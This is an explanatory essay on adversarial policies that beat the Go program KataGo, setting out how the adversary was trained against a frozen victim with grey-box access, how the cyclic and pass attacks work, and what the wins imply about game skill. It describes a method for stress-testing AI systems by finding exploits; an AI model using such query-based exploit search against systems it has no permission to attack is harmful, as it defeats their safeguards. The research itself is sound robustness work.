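# Adversarial policies and superhuman play: is a system that beats a strong player good at the game?

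## Go, game-playing programs and what it means to beat one

In 2022 researchers trained a program, which they call the adversary, to beat KataGo at the board game Go. KataGo was then the strongest publicly available Go program and far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) reports that the adversary wins more than 97% of its games against KataGo. Yet the adversary plays Go badly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and when the team let the public play it for a month on an online Go server, it settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. The results are therefore circular: the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. The adversary's wins are plainly not good evidence that it is strong, though beating a strong player normally would be. It is also hard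 to say what the defeats show about KataGo.

A policy is a rule, often a neural network, that chooses a move in every position. The victim is the fixed program under attack, here KataGo. An adversarial policy, or adversary, is a policy trained only to beat one victim through legal play, not to play well in general. An exploit is a way of winning that depends on a specific weakness in the opponent.

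### The game

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. Stones don't move once placed, but the opponent can capture them. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty intersections next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, they capture the whole group and remove it from the board, so misjudging a single group can lose a player dozens of points.

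Much of the fighting in Go is about whether a group can permanently escape capture. If a white group surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes, Black must fill both to capture it. A black stone in either eye has no liberties while the other eye is open, so Black can never fill both and the group is alive. A group that can neither make two eyes nor connect to a living group is usually dead, even though its stones may stay on the board until the end. Sometimes two groups of opposite colours hem each other in and neither has two eyes. The players then race to fill each other's liberties, and the group with more liberties usually survives. Learners pick up this kind of counting early. The cyclic attack, the main exploit against KataGo, targets this judgement. The adversary leads KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo's network rates as safe when the ring is about to be captured.

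A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each player then gets one point for every intersection their stones occupy or surround. White, who moves second, also receives a compensation called komi, typically 7.5 points, and the half point prevents ties. Human players agree at the end on which stones are dead and remove them before counting, but computer rules don't rely on agreement. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes the rules used in its matches, which remove only stones that an algorithm can prove dead and credit an empty region to a player only if it borders that player's stones alone. A player who passes before capturing a few stray enemy stones can therefore lose a huge territory, even if any human would consider those stones dead. The pass attack, a simpler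 exploit against KataGo, depends on this.

### How KataGo chooses a move

David Wu created KataGo. His paper *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes a design close to that of DeepMind's AlphaZero, with a neural network that evaluates a position in a single pass and a search that looks ahead. Gleave and colleagues compare the network to a human player's intuition and the search to simulation.

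The network has several outputs, or heads. The policy head gives each legal move a probability, which is high if the move is likely to be good. The value head estimates the probability that the player to move will win. Other heads, such as one that predicts which player will own each point at the end of the game, are used only to speed up training.

The search grows a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each addition starts from the position on the board and walks down the tree. At every step the program takes the move *c* with the highest score on the formula

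V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + n(c))

where V(c) is the average estimate over the positions already explored beyond *c*, P(c) is the policy head's probability for *c*, n(c) is the number of times the search has already gone through *c*, and N is the total of such counts for all the moves available at that point. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that the network recommends and the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks as n(c) grows. When the walk leaves the tree, the program adds the new position, evaluates it with the network, and starts again from the top. It finally plays one of the moves that the search has tried most, usually the most tried of all.

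A Go program's thinking time is usually measured in visits, the number of positions it searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that, without search, the KataGo network they attacked plays like a weak professional, and that beyond about 128 visits it plays better than any human. At 10 million visits, the highest setting at which they tested their adversary, a single move takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware. They estimated strength by linking ratings from one program to the next, back to matches against humans, which assumes that strength against one opponent carries over to others. That assumption fails for their own adversary, but this is little reason to doubt that KataGo at these settings beats people who play in the ordinary way.

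KataGo's network started from random play and learned from games against copies of itself (self-play), without seeing any human games. Training adjusts the policy head towards the moves that the search favoured and the value head towards the results of the games. A better network improves the search, which then supplies better moves to learn from. Wu's main run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. Volunteers have since lent their computers to continue the training, and Wang and colleagues estimate that the network they attacked had been trained for nearly 16,000 processor-days on more than 56 million games.

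### Why self-play promised to remove weaknesses

There was good reason to expect a program trained this way to have few weaknesses left. In self-play, the opponent is always exactly as strong as the learner, so it gets harder to beat as the learner improves. If one copy has a weakness, moves that exploit it win games, and training makes those moves more frequent. The copies that lose to them then learn to defend against them. Wang and colleagues accept that self-play will already have turned up most exploits that are easy to find, and they chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to attack.

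Game theory gives the argument a sharper form. Go is a zero-sum game, which means that whatever one player gains the other loses. Let v(A, B) be the average result of a player with policy A against an opponent with policy B, counting +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The best response to A is the policy B that makes v(A, B) as low as possible, or in other words the opponent that scores highest against A. A player who expects to meet the best response, whatever policy he picks, should pick the one that loses least to it, and so secures

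max over A of (min over B of v(A, B)).

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard result that a two-player zero-sum game has a minimax value, which is both the highest expected score a player can guarantee and the lowest to which the opponent can hold that player. A policy's exploitability is how far its expected score falls below this value when the opponent plays the best response to it. If the exploitability is zero, an attacker has no weakness to exploit. Mathematicians have proved that certain idealised forms of self-play converge on such a policy.

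Rock-paper-scissors shows how the practical forms can go wrong. The minimax value is zero, and a player secures it by choosing each of the three moves at random with equal probability. Against a player who always chooses rock, the best response is to always choose paper, which wins every round. But always choosing paper is no better a policy than always choosing rock, since it loses every round to scissors. A best response to one opponent can therefore do very poorly against others. The game is also non-transitive, since paper beats rock and rock beats scissors, but scissors beats paper.

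A program that learns rock-paper-scissors by beating its latest version will move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, without getting any better at the game. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out that self-play assumes a policy that beats the current version also beats all the earlier ones. The idealised schemes avoid this cycle because each new policy has to respond to the whole record of past play. KataGo's training is less strict. It samples from a moving window of recent games, and in Wu's main run a new network replaced the old one if it won at least 100 of 200 test games against it. That test would not show how the new network performs against a very different kind of opponent.

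So the hope that self-play would make Go programs robust depended on Go being mostly transitive, at least among strong players. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) gave reasons to think it is in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. They picture a game that people enjoy as a spinning top, where height is general strength and width is the amount of non-transitivity at that strength. Among middling players, styles counter one another in cycles. Towards the tip, the cycles die out and the stronger player simply wins. They prove that such cycles exist in Go. Two players could use their stones on one half of the board as a code and exchange at least 1,000 bits while each could still win or lose the game. Strategies could use this code to recognise each other and then win or lose according to a prearranged table, which allows a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. These strategies are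 weak, and hardly any human would play them.

Czarnecki and colleagues hypothesize that cycles fade near the top of the skill range, and they support this with data from nine games. The adversary fits this hypothesis poorly. In a simplified version of their model, strategies fall into layers, and every member of a higher layer beats every member of a lower one, so a cycle can never run across layers. Because KataGo, the professional, the amateur and the adversary form a cycle, they would all have to share a single layer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that layers mark levels of skill. Czarnecki and colleagues do warn of a related problem, that a learning algorithm trained to beat certain opponents may find very weak strategies that do so.

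### "Superhuman" and "solved"

A program can be superhuman at Go without playing perfectly, so the adversary's wins do not by themselves show that KataGo's mastery was an illusion from the start. Reading them that way comes partly from confusing "superhuman" with "solved". A superhuman program beats the best human players, while a game is solved, in the mathematical sense, when somebody has established what happens under perfect play. Noughts and crosses is solved, and perfect play leads to a draw. Go with a half-point komi has no draws, so perfect play must give the win to one colour, but nobody knows which colour wins on the full board. With some 10^172 possible positions, nobody is likely to find out by calculation.

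*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post from early 2023 that explained the attack to a wider public, originally said that the attack had "unsolved" Go. Readers objected that Go had never been solved. One of them also called the framing misleading because the humans who beat KataGo were using a strategy that a training program had found with a great deal of computation. The writer then changed the title and instead objected to calling KataGo "superhuman", on the ground that strong human players can learn the exploit and win with it.

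Wang and colleagues note at the outset that a program that has not solved Go must have weaknesses. A program with more training or a longer search could be expected to beat KataGo, and they do not count such a win as an attack. They looked for non-transitivity, meaning an opponent that beats KataGo but loses to players KataGo beats, because such a result suggests that the wins come from a specific weakness in KataGo.

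Go programs earned the label "superhuman" in the second half of the 2010s. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Lee later called such programs an "entity that cannot be defeated". In 2017 its successor AlphaGo Zero passed human level without using any human games, and open programs followed. Facebook's ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, and Leela Zero grew out of a distributed public project. KataGo then overtook ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still describes KataGo as the leading Go program, and *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses it to evaluate positions. But KataGo remains vulnerable to adversarial play. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports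 that a retrained adversary won more than half its games against a KataGo network from May 2024.

These programs earned their reputation in famous matches against people who were trying to play good Go. KataGo had been public for three years and professionals used it regularly, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness before they trained a program to look for one.

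### Four answers

Whether the adversary is good at Go, and whether KataGo is, depends on what it means to be good at a game. On one view, whoever wins under the rules is the better player, wherever the winning idea came from. On a second, skill is a matter of results against a whole range of opponents, which ratings are meant to summarise. On a third, a player is good to the extent that no opponent, however specialised, can find a way to beat it. On a fourth, a good player understands what decides the game, such as which groups are alive and which are dead, and wins because of that understanding.

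## The experiments: a weak Go program that beats KataGo

### Earlier attacks on simulated robots

The attack on KataGo adapts a method that researchers first tried on simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) set up contests between pairs of jointed figures in a physics simulator. The victims were policies that another team had trained by self-play. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games, while the adversarial blocker stopped it in 86%. The adversarial blocker never stood up, and instead dropped to the ground and lay in contorted positions.

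To find out why, the team blinded the runner to its opponent by replacing its information about the blocker's position with a fixed value. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the adversary. Against the ordinary blocker, blinding the runner raised the blocker's share of wins from 47% to 78%. So the adversary won mainly by affecting what the runner saw, not by getting in its way. Odd behaviour alone was not enough, since opponents that moved at random or lay still beat the runner less than 1% of the time.

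The method worked less evenly in a sumo contest, where a player that falls over loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less often than ordinary opponents did. Training an adversary took 20 million time steps, less than 3% of what the victims had needed. When Gleave and colleagues retrained a victim against its adversary, the victim learned to beat it, but they then trained a new adversary that won by physically interfering with the victim.

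*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* points out that these victims performed below human level, so their weaknesses might have come from limited ability. A runner that fails when it sees a body on the floor may just be a poor runner. KataGo was a better test because limited ability could not explain its defeats.

### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues kept the idea of training against a fixed victim and combined it with the kind of search that KataGo itself uses. Their adversary starts as a random network with no knowledge of Go. It has only 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the KataGo network under attack, and needs about a fiftieth of the computation to evaluate a position. The team did not start from a copy of KataGo because their rules for the attack did not allow them to copy its weights (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts). They also thought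 that a random start would encourage the adversary to explore for weaknesses, whereas a copy might only have become a stronger Go player.

The adversary then plays repeatedly against KataGo, whose network stays frozen. The adversary learns only from positions where it is the adversary's turn, because the aim is to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. The team call this victim-play, in contrast to self-play.

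The search also had to change, because the adversary's opponent doesn't choose moves the way the adversary does, as it would in self-play. In positions where the adversary is to move, its search chooses a continuation with much the same formula as KataGo. Where KataGo is to move, the search runs KataGo's own network on the position and draws a reply at random, using the policy head's probabilities. An ordinary search discards a trap once it finds the reply that refutes it, but the adversary's search will keep the trap if KataGo's network rarely suggests that reply.

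The prediction is approximate because KataGo normally searches before it moves and the adversary's model of it does not. The team also built a version that runs a full KataGo search for each prediction. This version predicts better but multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses, so the team mostly used the version without this search.

All this requires what the team call grey-box access. They could feed any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but did not use the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access to it. The attackers in the robot experiments had less access, since they saw only their victims' moves.

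A random network loses practically every game against KataGo, and learning to win from losses alone is hard, so the team used a curriculum. KataGo's developers have published networks from throughout its training, and the adversary started against a small, early one. It moved on to a later network once it was winning more than half its games. After eleven networks it reached the strongest, which was still playing without search. The team then increased KataGo's search in steps to 131,072 visits per move, and the adversary had to win three-quarters of its games before each increase.

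The first adversary trained this way relied on the pass attack. The team therefore patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it had any legal move outside its own secure territory. The patch hardly affected KataGo's strength. With 2,048 visits each, the patched program won 461 of 1,000 games against the original. The team also trained a second adversary from scratch against the patched program, and this adversary learned the cyclic attack.

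The adversary developed this attack gradually. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, looked through games from different stages of the training and could see no consistent strategy in the early ones. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was luring KataGo into building one large group with few liberties and surrounding it with stones that KataGo could have captured at any time. KataGo would fail to detect that the large group was running out of liberties, but only when it played without search. By about 270 million steps the large group had usually become a ring, and towards 500 million the adversary was setting up rings whose capture was more moves away. It started to win consistently against KataGo with search only at that stage.

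The whole run took the equivalent of about 2,223 days on a single V100 graphics processor, or 14% of the compute estimated for KataGo. That percentage is probably too high, because the team could only set a lower limit on the compute for the later part of KataGo's training. They assumed that each new piece of training data took at least as much compute to produce as the earlier ones had. The adversary played about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total, but its games took a lot of compute because KataGo was searching so heavily by the end of the curriculum. After using about half of its compute, or 7.6% of KataGo's, the adversary already won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

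### One game from start to finish

Pelrine annotated a typical game on the *Game analysis* page of the project's website. KataGo plays Black with the patch and 1,600 visits per move, and a slightly earlier version of the adversary plays White.

The adversary plays poor moves from the start. By move 9 KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 90%, and Pelrine agrees that a human in the same position would have a large advantage in a high-level match. At move 20 the adversary begins to build a small square group that is dead by any normal judgement, in one quarter of the board. Elsewhere it plays close to the edge, mostly on the second and third lines, and leaves the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects this helps later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that ignoring moves there looks safe.

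At move 74 the adversary starts to use the dead stones. KataGo's stones have gone around them, and over the next hundred moves or so they join into a closed ring around the dead group, a shape that is normally very rare in Go. Meanwhile the adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could save its stones with simple moves and win by a huge margin, but it plays elsewhere. Pelrine thinks that any human of KataGo's usual strength would find the saving moves at once, and that even someone who had played for a few months might. At move 189 the adversary closes the last way out, and KataGo can no longer save the ring. The game continues for another 109 moves, and the adversary wins by 83.5 points.

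In most such games KataGo's estimate of its own chances stays above 99% until very late, often until one move before the capture. Occasionally it swings up and down before the final drop. In another game on the same page, KataGo's estimate was 91% at move 248, less than 1% at move 250, and back above 99% by move 254. It fell below 1% again at move 266, returned to 99% at move 268, and dropped for the last time at move 272, one move before the adversary captured the ring. The adversary's estimates change much more slowly in these games and are less confident.

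KataGo's confidence is generally reasonable. A large, well-connected group is safe in almost any ordinary game, and if the ring were safe, KataGo would be winning easily. Its evaluation is wrong only about the ring's safety, but the result of the game depends on that.

### How often the adversary wins

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all the matches below. The second column shows whether KataGo had the patch against early passing.

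| KataGo's search per move | Patched? | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| None | No | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | No | 50 | 72% |

The matches against the unpatched program matter because the patch introduced a new weakness. Sometimes the best move in Go is to pass, and the patched KataGo could not always do so. Wang and colleagues trained a different adversary, starting from an early KataGo network, that learned to steer the game into positions where KataGo needed to pass but couldn't. This adversary consistently beat the patched program but lost to the unpatched one. The cyclic adversary beats both, so its wins do not depend on the patch.

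The figures for long searches are less certain. The adversary's 72% win rate over 50 games is compatible with a true rate of about 58% to 84%, though even at 58% KataGo loses more often than it wins. To finish the games in reasonable time, the team also had to spread the 10 million visits over 1,024 parallel threads, which makes a given number of visits somewhat less effective.

Most of the sample games on the website's *Cyclic attack* page end with the adversary ahead by more than 100 points. When it loses, it tends to lose just as heavily. It lost two games against KataGo at 10 million visits by 127.5 and 282.5 points. One would expect such margins, because the adversary gives up most of the board to build the ring and has nothing else if KataGo's stones escape. It wins only on boards of 12×12 or larger, the sizes on which it builds rings.

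More search helps KataGo. Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. Given 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten. However, the fully trained adversary partly offsets this by setting deeper traps. In 25 of its wins against KataGo at 1,600 visits, the capture came on average 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. In 25 wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves, so KataGo had to search further ahead to detect the threat. The team also took five decisive positions from games KataGo had lost at 1 million visits and gave it a billion visits for each, but it chose a losing move in all five.

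KataGo does not lose to just any strange play. The team wrote several simple attacks by hand, including one that plays random moves around the edge of the board and one that mirrors the opponent's moves across a diagonal. None worked well against the patched program, even when it played without search. As with the robots, the adversary's moves look aimless, but training selected them for their effect on one opponent.

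### Other programs, and a human who learned the attack

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, so the team tested it on two other programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Both programs were playing at superhuman strength, with up to 40,000 visits per move for Leela Zero and 80,000 for ELF OpenGo. The adversary was at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies, and the other programs kept choosing different moves. Thirteen wins are too few to estimate either rate precisely, but the best human players almost never beat these programs. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* later found that a program built on a transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's, also lost 2.5% of its games to the same adversary when playing at 512 visits.

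Pelrine's own games are stronger evidence that other programs share the weakness. He plays at 6 dan, a high amateur grade that *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compares to an international master in chess. He studied the adversary's game records and then played without computer help. His plan was to build a small group for the program to surround, surround the resulting ring, and make the capture certain before the program reacted. Meanwhile, he had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

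The *Human games* section of the project's website lists his wins. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move, and took six of nine games from Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. On KGS, an online Go server, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based bot that was then the strongest available there. He also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

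Pelrine then played the same bot, JBXKata005, in handicap games, where one player places extra stones on the board before play begins. He gave the bot three stones, then five, then nine, and won each time. A professional given nine stones would be practically certain to beat any human or machine. In the nine-stone game, the bot's stones formed a ring around Pelrine's first group from the start, and his encirclement of that ring had several holes. The bot could easily have made the ring safe or captured some of the stones around it. It did neither, and resigned after Pelrine captured the ring.

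No human is good enough at ordinary Go to win that game. Pelrine's general skill no doubt helped him carry out the plan, but he could only have won because the bot misjudged the ring. His games also show that the adversary had found an idea that a person could understand and use in new positions, not just a memorised sequence of moves or a peculiarity of one network. Other players have since used it to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, a Chinese program whose code is not public.

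### How weak is the adversary?

The novice who beat the adversary was Tony Wang, one of the lead researchers. He won both his games against it, by 65.5 points as White and 36.5 as Black. Two games against one person are weak evidence on their own, but the public bot on KGS got its beginner's rating from more than 2,300 games.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge a problem with both tests. The adversary chooses its moves by predicting its opponent's replies, but in these games it used KataGo's network to predict the replies of human players. The team conjectures that it would not have won many more games with an accurate model of them, because the attack transfers poorly even between different KataGo networks.

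The evidence for poor transfer is that, as the adversary got better at beating the strongest KataGo network, it got worse at beating a much weaker one, a small network from early in KataGo's training. Pelrine doubts that the early network evaluates rings any better. He thinks it plays more defensive moves when it is far ahead, whether or not they are needed, and that some of these happen to save the ring. Human beginners often play this way too.

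The adversary loses some games because it predicts its opponent's moves wrongly. Pelrine examined ten games that it lost to KataGo with search. In four of them, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn with correct play, but it let the stones escape. In some of these cases, the adversary had modeled KataGo without search, so it predicted that KataGo would keep ignoring the danger and delayed the capture. The model was even less accurate for humans, so the rating of 17 kyu may well understate how strongly the same network could play with better predictions.

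It is unlikely to understate the adversary's skill by much. The opening moves that Pelrine criticised came from games against KataGo, where the adversary's predictions were most accurate. The adversary did best with between 128 and 600 visits and did not improve with more, whereas KataGo gets steadily stronger with more search. Training against human players might produce a policy that regularly beats novices, but it would be a different policy from the one that beats KataGo.

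## First view: whoever wins is good at the game

The adversary gives away most of the board and loses to a novice, but it beats KataGo. On the first view of skill, winning makes the adversary the better player in games between the two. The rules of Go fix which moves are legal and how to count the score, but include nothing about sound openings or knowing which groups are alive. Anyone who accepts that a win was legal and still dismisses it is applying a standard that isn't part of the game.

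The game designer David Sirlin defends this view for competitive video games in *Playing to Win*, a book for people who want to win tournaments, and in the shorter *Playing to Win Overview*. He uses the players' word "scrub" for someone who will never get good because he obeys rules he has made up. In many fighting games, for example, a player can block almost any attack, so the designers include throws to damage an opponent who only blocks. Scrubs call repeated throws "cheap". Sirlin once threw an opponent five times in a row, and the opponent, who was good at much harder moves, complained. Sirlin answers that if a repeated move is easy to counter, a skilled opponent should counter it, and if it is hard to counter, it would be foolish not to use it. He suspects that people who make this complaint define skill as whatever part of the game they are good at.

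Much the same is true of KataGo. It isn't a scrub, since it follows no made-up rules, but it loses to one idea over and over. A superhuman player should see the trap if it is easy to see, and if it is hard to see, a player who can set it has something that KataGo lacks. Someone who insists that KataGo is still the better player because its openings and fighting are better may be defining skill as the parts of Go that KataGo is good at.

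Sirlin applies his argument even to programming errors. *Street Fighter Alpha 2* has a bug that lets a player land the most powerful attack on an opponent who should have been able to block it. This became the dominant tactic and players developed new strategies around it, but Sirlin thinks the game was still great. He accepts that tournament organisers have to ban a few things, and that using a banned tactic is cheating. But those bans are part of the competition's rules, and players who invent their own are playing a different game from everyone else.

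### Does it matter where the winning idea came from?

In KataGo's case, people objected less to the ugliness of the attack than to the fact that it came from a training program. When a reader of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* raised this objection, its writer replied that such help was not fundamentally different from the way chess players already prepare with computers. Before a game against Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated chess player, the writer would study Carlsen's games with a computer and play any refutation it found of one of his favourite openings. Nobody would say that the computer had beaten Carlsen. Nor would anyone give the credit to a friend who found the refutation, or to a book that Carlsen hadn't read. Players win by knowing things their opponents don't, and the match score is the same however they learned them.

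The reader answered with a more extreme case, in which the challenger had a simulator of Carlsen and could query it millions of times, much as the adversary did with KataGo during training. The reader thought it would then be "borderline" whether the challenger was the one beating Carlsen.

The writer disagreed, because the challenger still has to play the game alone. Nobody can memorise a complete tree of winning lines, so the simulator would have to teach something short and general that the challenger could apply to many positions. If a human trainer taught the same thing, we would call it a tactic or a strategy. The writer conceded that if the simulator discovered two odd opening moves that would give Carlsen a stroke and make him play at random, playing them would not count as beating him. The writer's reason was that the trick is so simple, however hard it had been to find.

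By this test, Pelrine's wins over KataGo came from preparation, since he had learned a general plan and had to adapt it to each new game. According to the post, the method works reliably only for people who are good at ordinary Go.

The adversary does less well on this test, because it consults KataGo's own network during the game instead of learning a lesson beforehand and then playing alone. A chess player who consulted a simulator of Carlsen at the board would be cheating, and the writer agrees that taking moves from an engine during a game is cheating too. The researchers' matches allowed the adversary to consult the network, so it broke no rule. But the preparation argument doesn't apply here, so a defender of the adversary's wins has to rely on their being legal.

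It is hard to draw the line by counting queries, since studying a thousand of Carlsen's games differs only in degree from playing a million against a simulator of him. Whether the challenger has a copy of the opponent is a better criterion. A copy is a large advantage, and a tournament could reasonably forbid it, but that would be a rule about fairness. If Carlsen also had a simulator of the challenger, the contest would be fair again, and we could still ask how much of the winner's success was skill.

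I think the more important difference is that Carlsen can respond.

Another reader of the post expected that he already had an answer to the refutation and was saving it for a serious opponent. A surprise may work on a person only once or twice, whereas the adversary repeats one discovery for a thousand games against a frozen network that cannot learn from it. In Sirlin's account of expert play, opponents also learn. Strong players find an overpowering tactic, their opponents find a counter, and the first players then need an answer to that. A tactic that survives this process is better evidence of skill than one that nobody has had a chance to counter.

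### People who played against a program's weaknesses

Players were targeting the weaknesses of strong programs before anyone attacked KataGo. In 2018 the grandmaster Andrew Tang played a series of fast chess games against Leela Chess Zero, a program trained by self-play. According to Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero*, he lost every game before the last phase, then drew three of its eight games, which gave each player one minute. In all three draws he used a fortress, a position the stronger side cannot break into, and the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

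Video games produced similar cases. In 2017 OpenAI's program for one-on-one games of *Dota 2* beat professionals, but weaker players then beat it by luring the game's computer-controlled soldiers into chasing them, which disrupted its play. Its successor OpenAI Five, which played in teams of five, lost only 42 of more than 7,000 public games in 2019. In January 2019 the professional *StarCraft II* player Grzegorz Komincz, who had lost five games to DeepMind's AlphaStar, beat a new version by flying a few units in and out of its base. AlphaStar kept pulling its army back to deal with them.

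Go programs had known weaknesses too. In a reply to readers of the 2023 post, one of the KataGo researchers mentioned ladders (long capturing sequences that run diagonally across the board) and a complicated corner opening named after the professional Mi Yuting. Developers had already built countermeasures to both, so players could no longer exploit either weakness to win consistently.

In the most recent case, in July 2026, Shin Jinseo, ranked first in the world, beat KataGo two games to one in Seoul with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) calls this the first official series win by a human over KataGo under these conditions. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다*, Shin had five hours per game plus one 30-second overtime period, while KataGo had no overall limit but had to play each move within 20 seconds.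 KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards.

Shin did not claim to be KataGo's equal. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that he chose a two-stone handicap because he thought that humans cannot beat such programs in an even game and that three stones would give him the advantage. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*, he describes preparing for this kind of opponent by training against a program of similar strength, which at first won every game they played at two stones. He put his chances below 10% if the game turned into a fight and at 60 to 70% if he could take it into the endgame, so he planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead.

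In the first game, KataGo's second move was an unusual approach to one of Shin's corner stones. Shin thought the move might have lost KataGo about a point, but it made his month of preparation useless, and he resigned after 245 moves.

He won the second game by 4.5 points. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that he played a standard corner sequence of more than 50 moves without a mistake, which settled a quarter of the board and left less room for complications. Later he departed from his plan, cut a large white group in two and came out ahead in the fight.

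In the third game Shin avoided major fights and won by 11.5 points. Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* quotes the commentator Park Jung-sang as saying that Shin knowingly accepted a small loss in one corner to keep the game simple.

Shin's strategy did exploit a weakness. He said afterwards that the program takes no desperate risks even when it is behind. One would expect this from self-play, since a program that trains against its equals gains little by gambling on mistakes that only a weaker player would make. But KataGo did not collapse as it does when it loses a ring. Shin had to play accurately for hours to keep a lead he had been given, and he told Kyunghyang Shinmun that it would be hard to win an even game by defending this way.

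### From one opponent to the game

The score of a short match is weak evidence. Shin himself said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. A player who wins one game in three on average would still win at least two games of a three-game match about 26% of the time. The adversary has played enough games against KataGo to avoid this problem.

Yet even a thousand games between players A and B show only how well A does against B. Being good at Go isn't specific to one opponent, so we can infer from these games that A is good only by assuming that A's results against B are a guide to its results against other opponents.

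Among human players, someone who beats a strong player is usually good at the game. The adversary won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo. One of the KataGo researchers calculated that a player with that win rate against the world's top-rated human, then rated 3828, would have a rating of about 3245 and a place in the world's top 250. ELF OpenGo is stronger than any human, so by this reasoning the adversary should be at least that good, but it loses to a novice.

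Comparing Shin with Pelrine leads to an equally odd conclusion. Shin took a two-stone handicap against KataGo and won two games out of three. Pelrine, an amateur, gave a KataGo-based bot a nine-stone handicap and won. The programs were different versions, three years apart, so the results are not strictly comparable. But if we judged only by results against KataGo, Pelrine would look like a much stronger player than Shin, which nobody believes.

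Someone who holds the first view can reply that skill is always relative to an opponent. Pelrine was better than Shin at beating KataGo and Shin is better at beating professionals, but on this view there is no further fact about which of them is better at Go. This position is consistent, and it is enough for some purposes, such as predicting that the adversary will probably win its next game against KataGo.

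But on this view, no ranking could agree with all the results, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human players, and human players beat the adversary. Calling a program "superhuman" would also require listing the opponents it beats. Some of the people closest to the case already qualify the word. Gleave told Scientific American that his team now calls such programs "typically superhuman", and Wu described strong Go programs as superhuman on average but not in the worst cases.

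Most people who call someone good at Go are also predicting how that person will do against new opponents. Sirlin seems to mean this too. He is writing for people who want to become champions, and a champion has to beat whoever enters the tournament, including players who have studied the champion's favourite tactics. By that standard, the adversary's wins over KataGo count in full, but so do its losses to novices, and any judgment of its skill depends on which opponents we include and how much weight we give each.

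## Second view: skill is strength against a range of opponents

On the second view, KataGo is good at Go because it beats nearly everyone. By the same standard, the adversary is bad at Go, since it beats almost no one except KataGo. KataGo's losses to it count as one terrible result among thousands of good ones. Human champions can also have a losing record against a particular rival without anyone doubting that they can play.

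Gleave and Wu both described KataGo in these terms in 2024. Gleave called it "typically superhuman", and Wu called it "superhuman on average". In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Gleave added that the newer adversaries were still weak and that his team had beaten them fairly easily. Wang and colleagues had expected a Go program's average results to be a reasonable guide to its worst ones, because every opponent in Go is trying to win.

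### Elo ratings

Most competitive games sum up a player's record in a rating. The best-known system is the one Arpad Elo devised for chess, which is still in wide use, including for language models, as *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes. It gives each player *i* a number r_i and predicts results with the formula

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i) / 400))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two ratings. A player 200 points ahead should win about 76% of games, and one 400 points ahead about 91%. After each game the system compares the result with the prediction, multiplies the gap by a constant such as 32, and moves both ratings by that amount. A favourite with a 97% chance gains about one point for winning, while an outsider with a 3% chance gains 31. The ratings settle when the predictions match the results on average.

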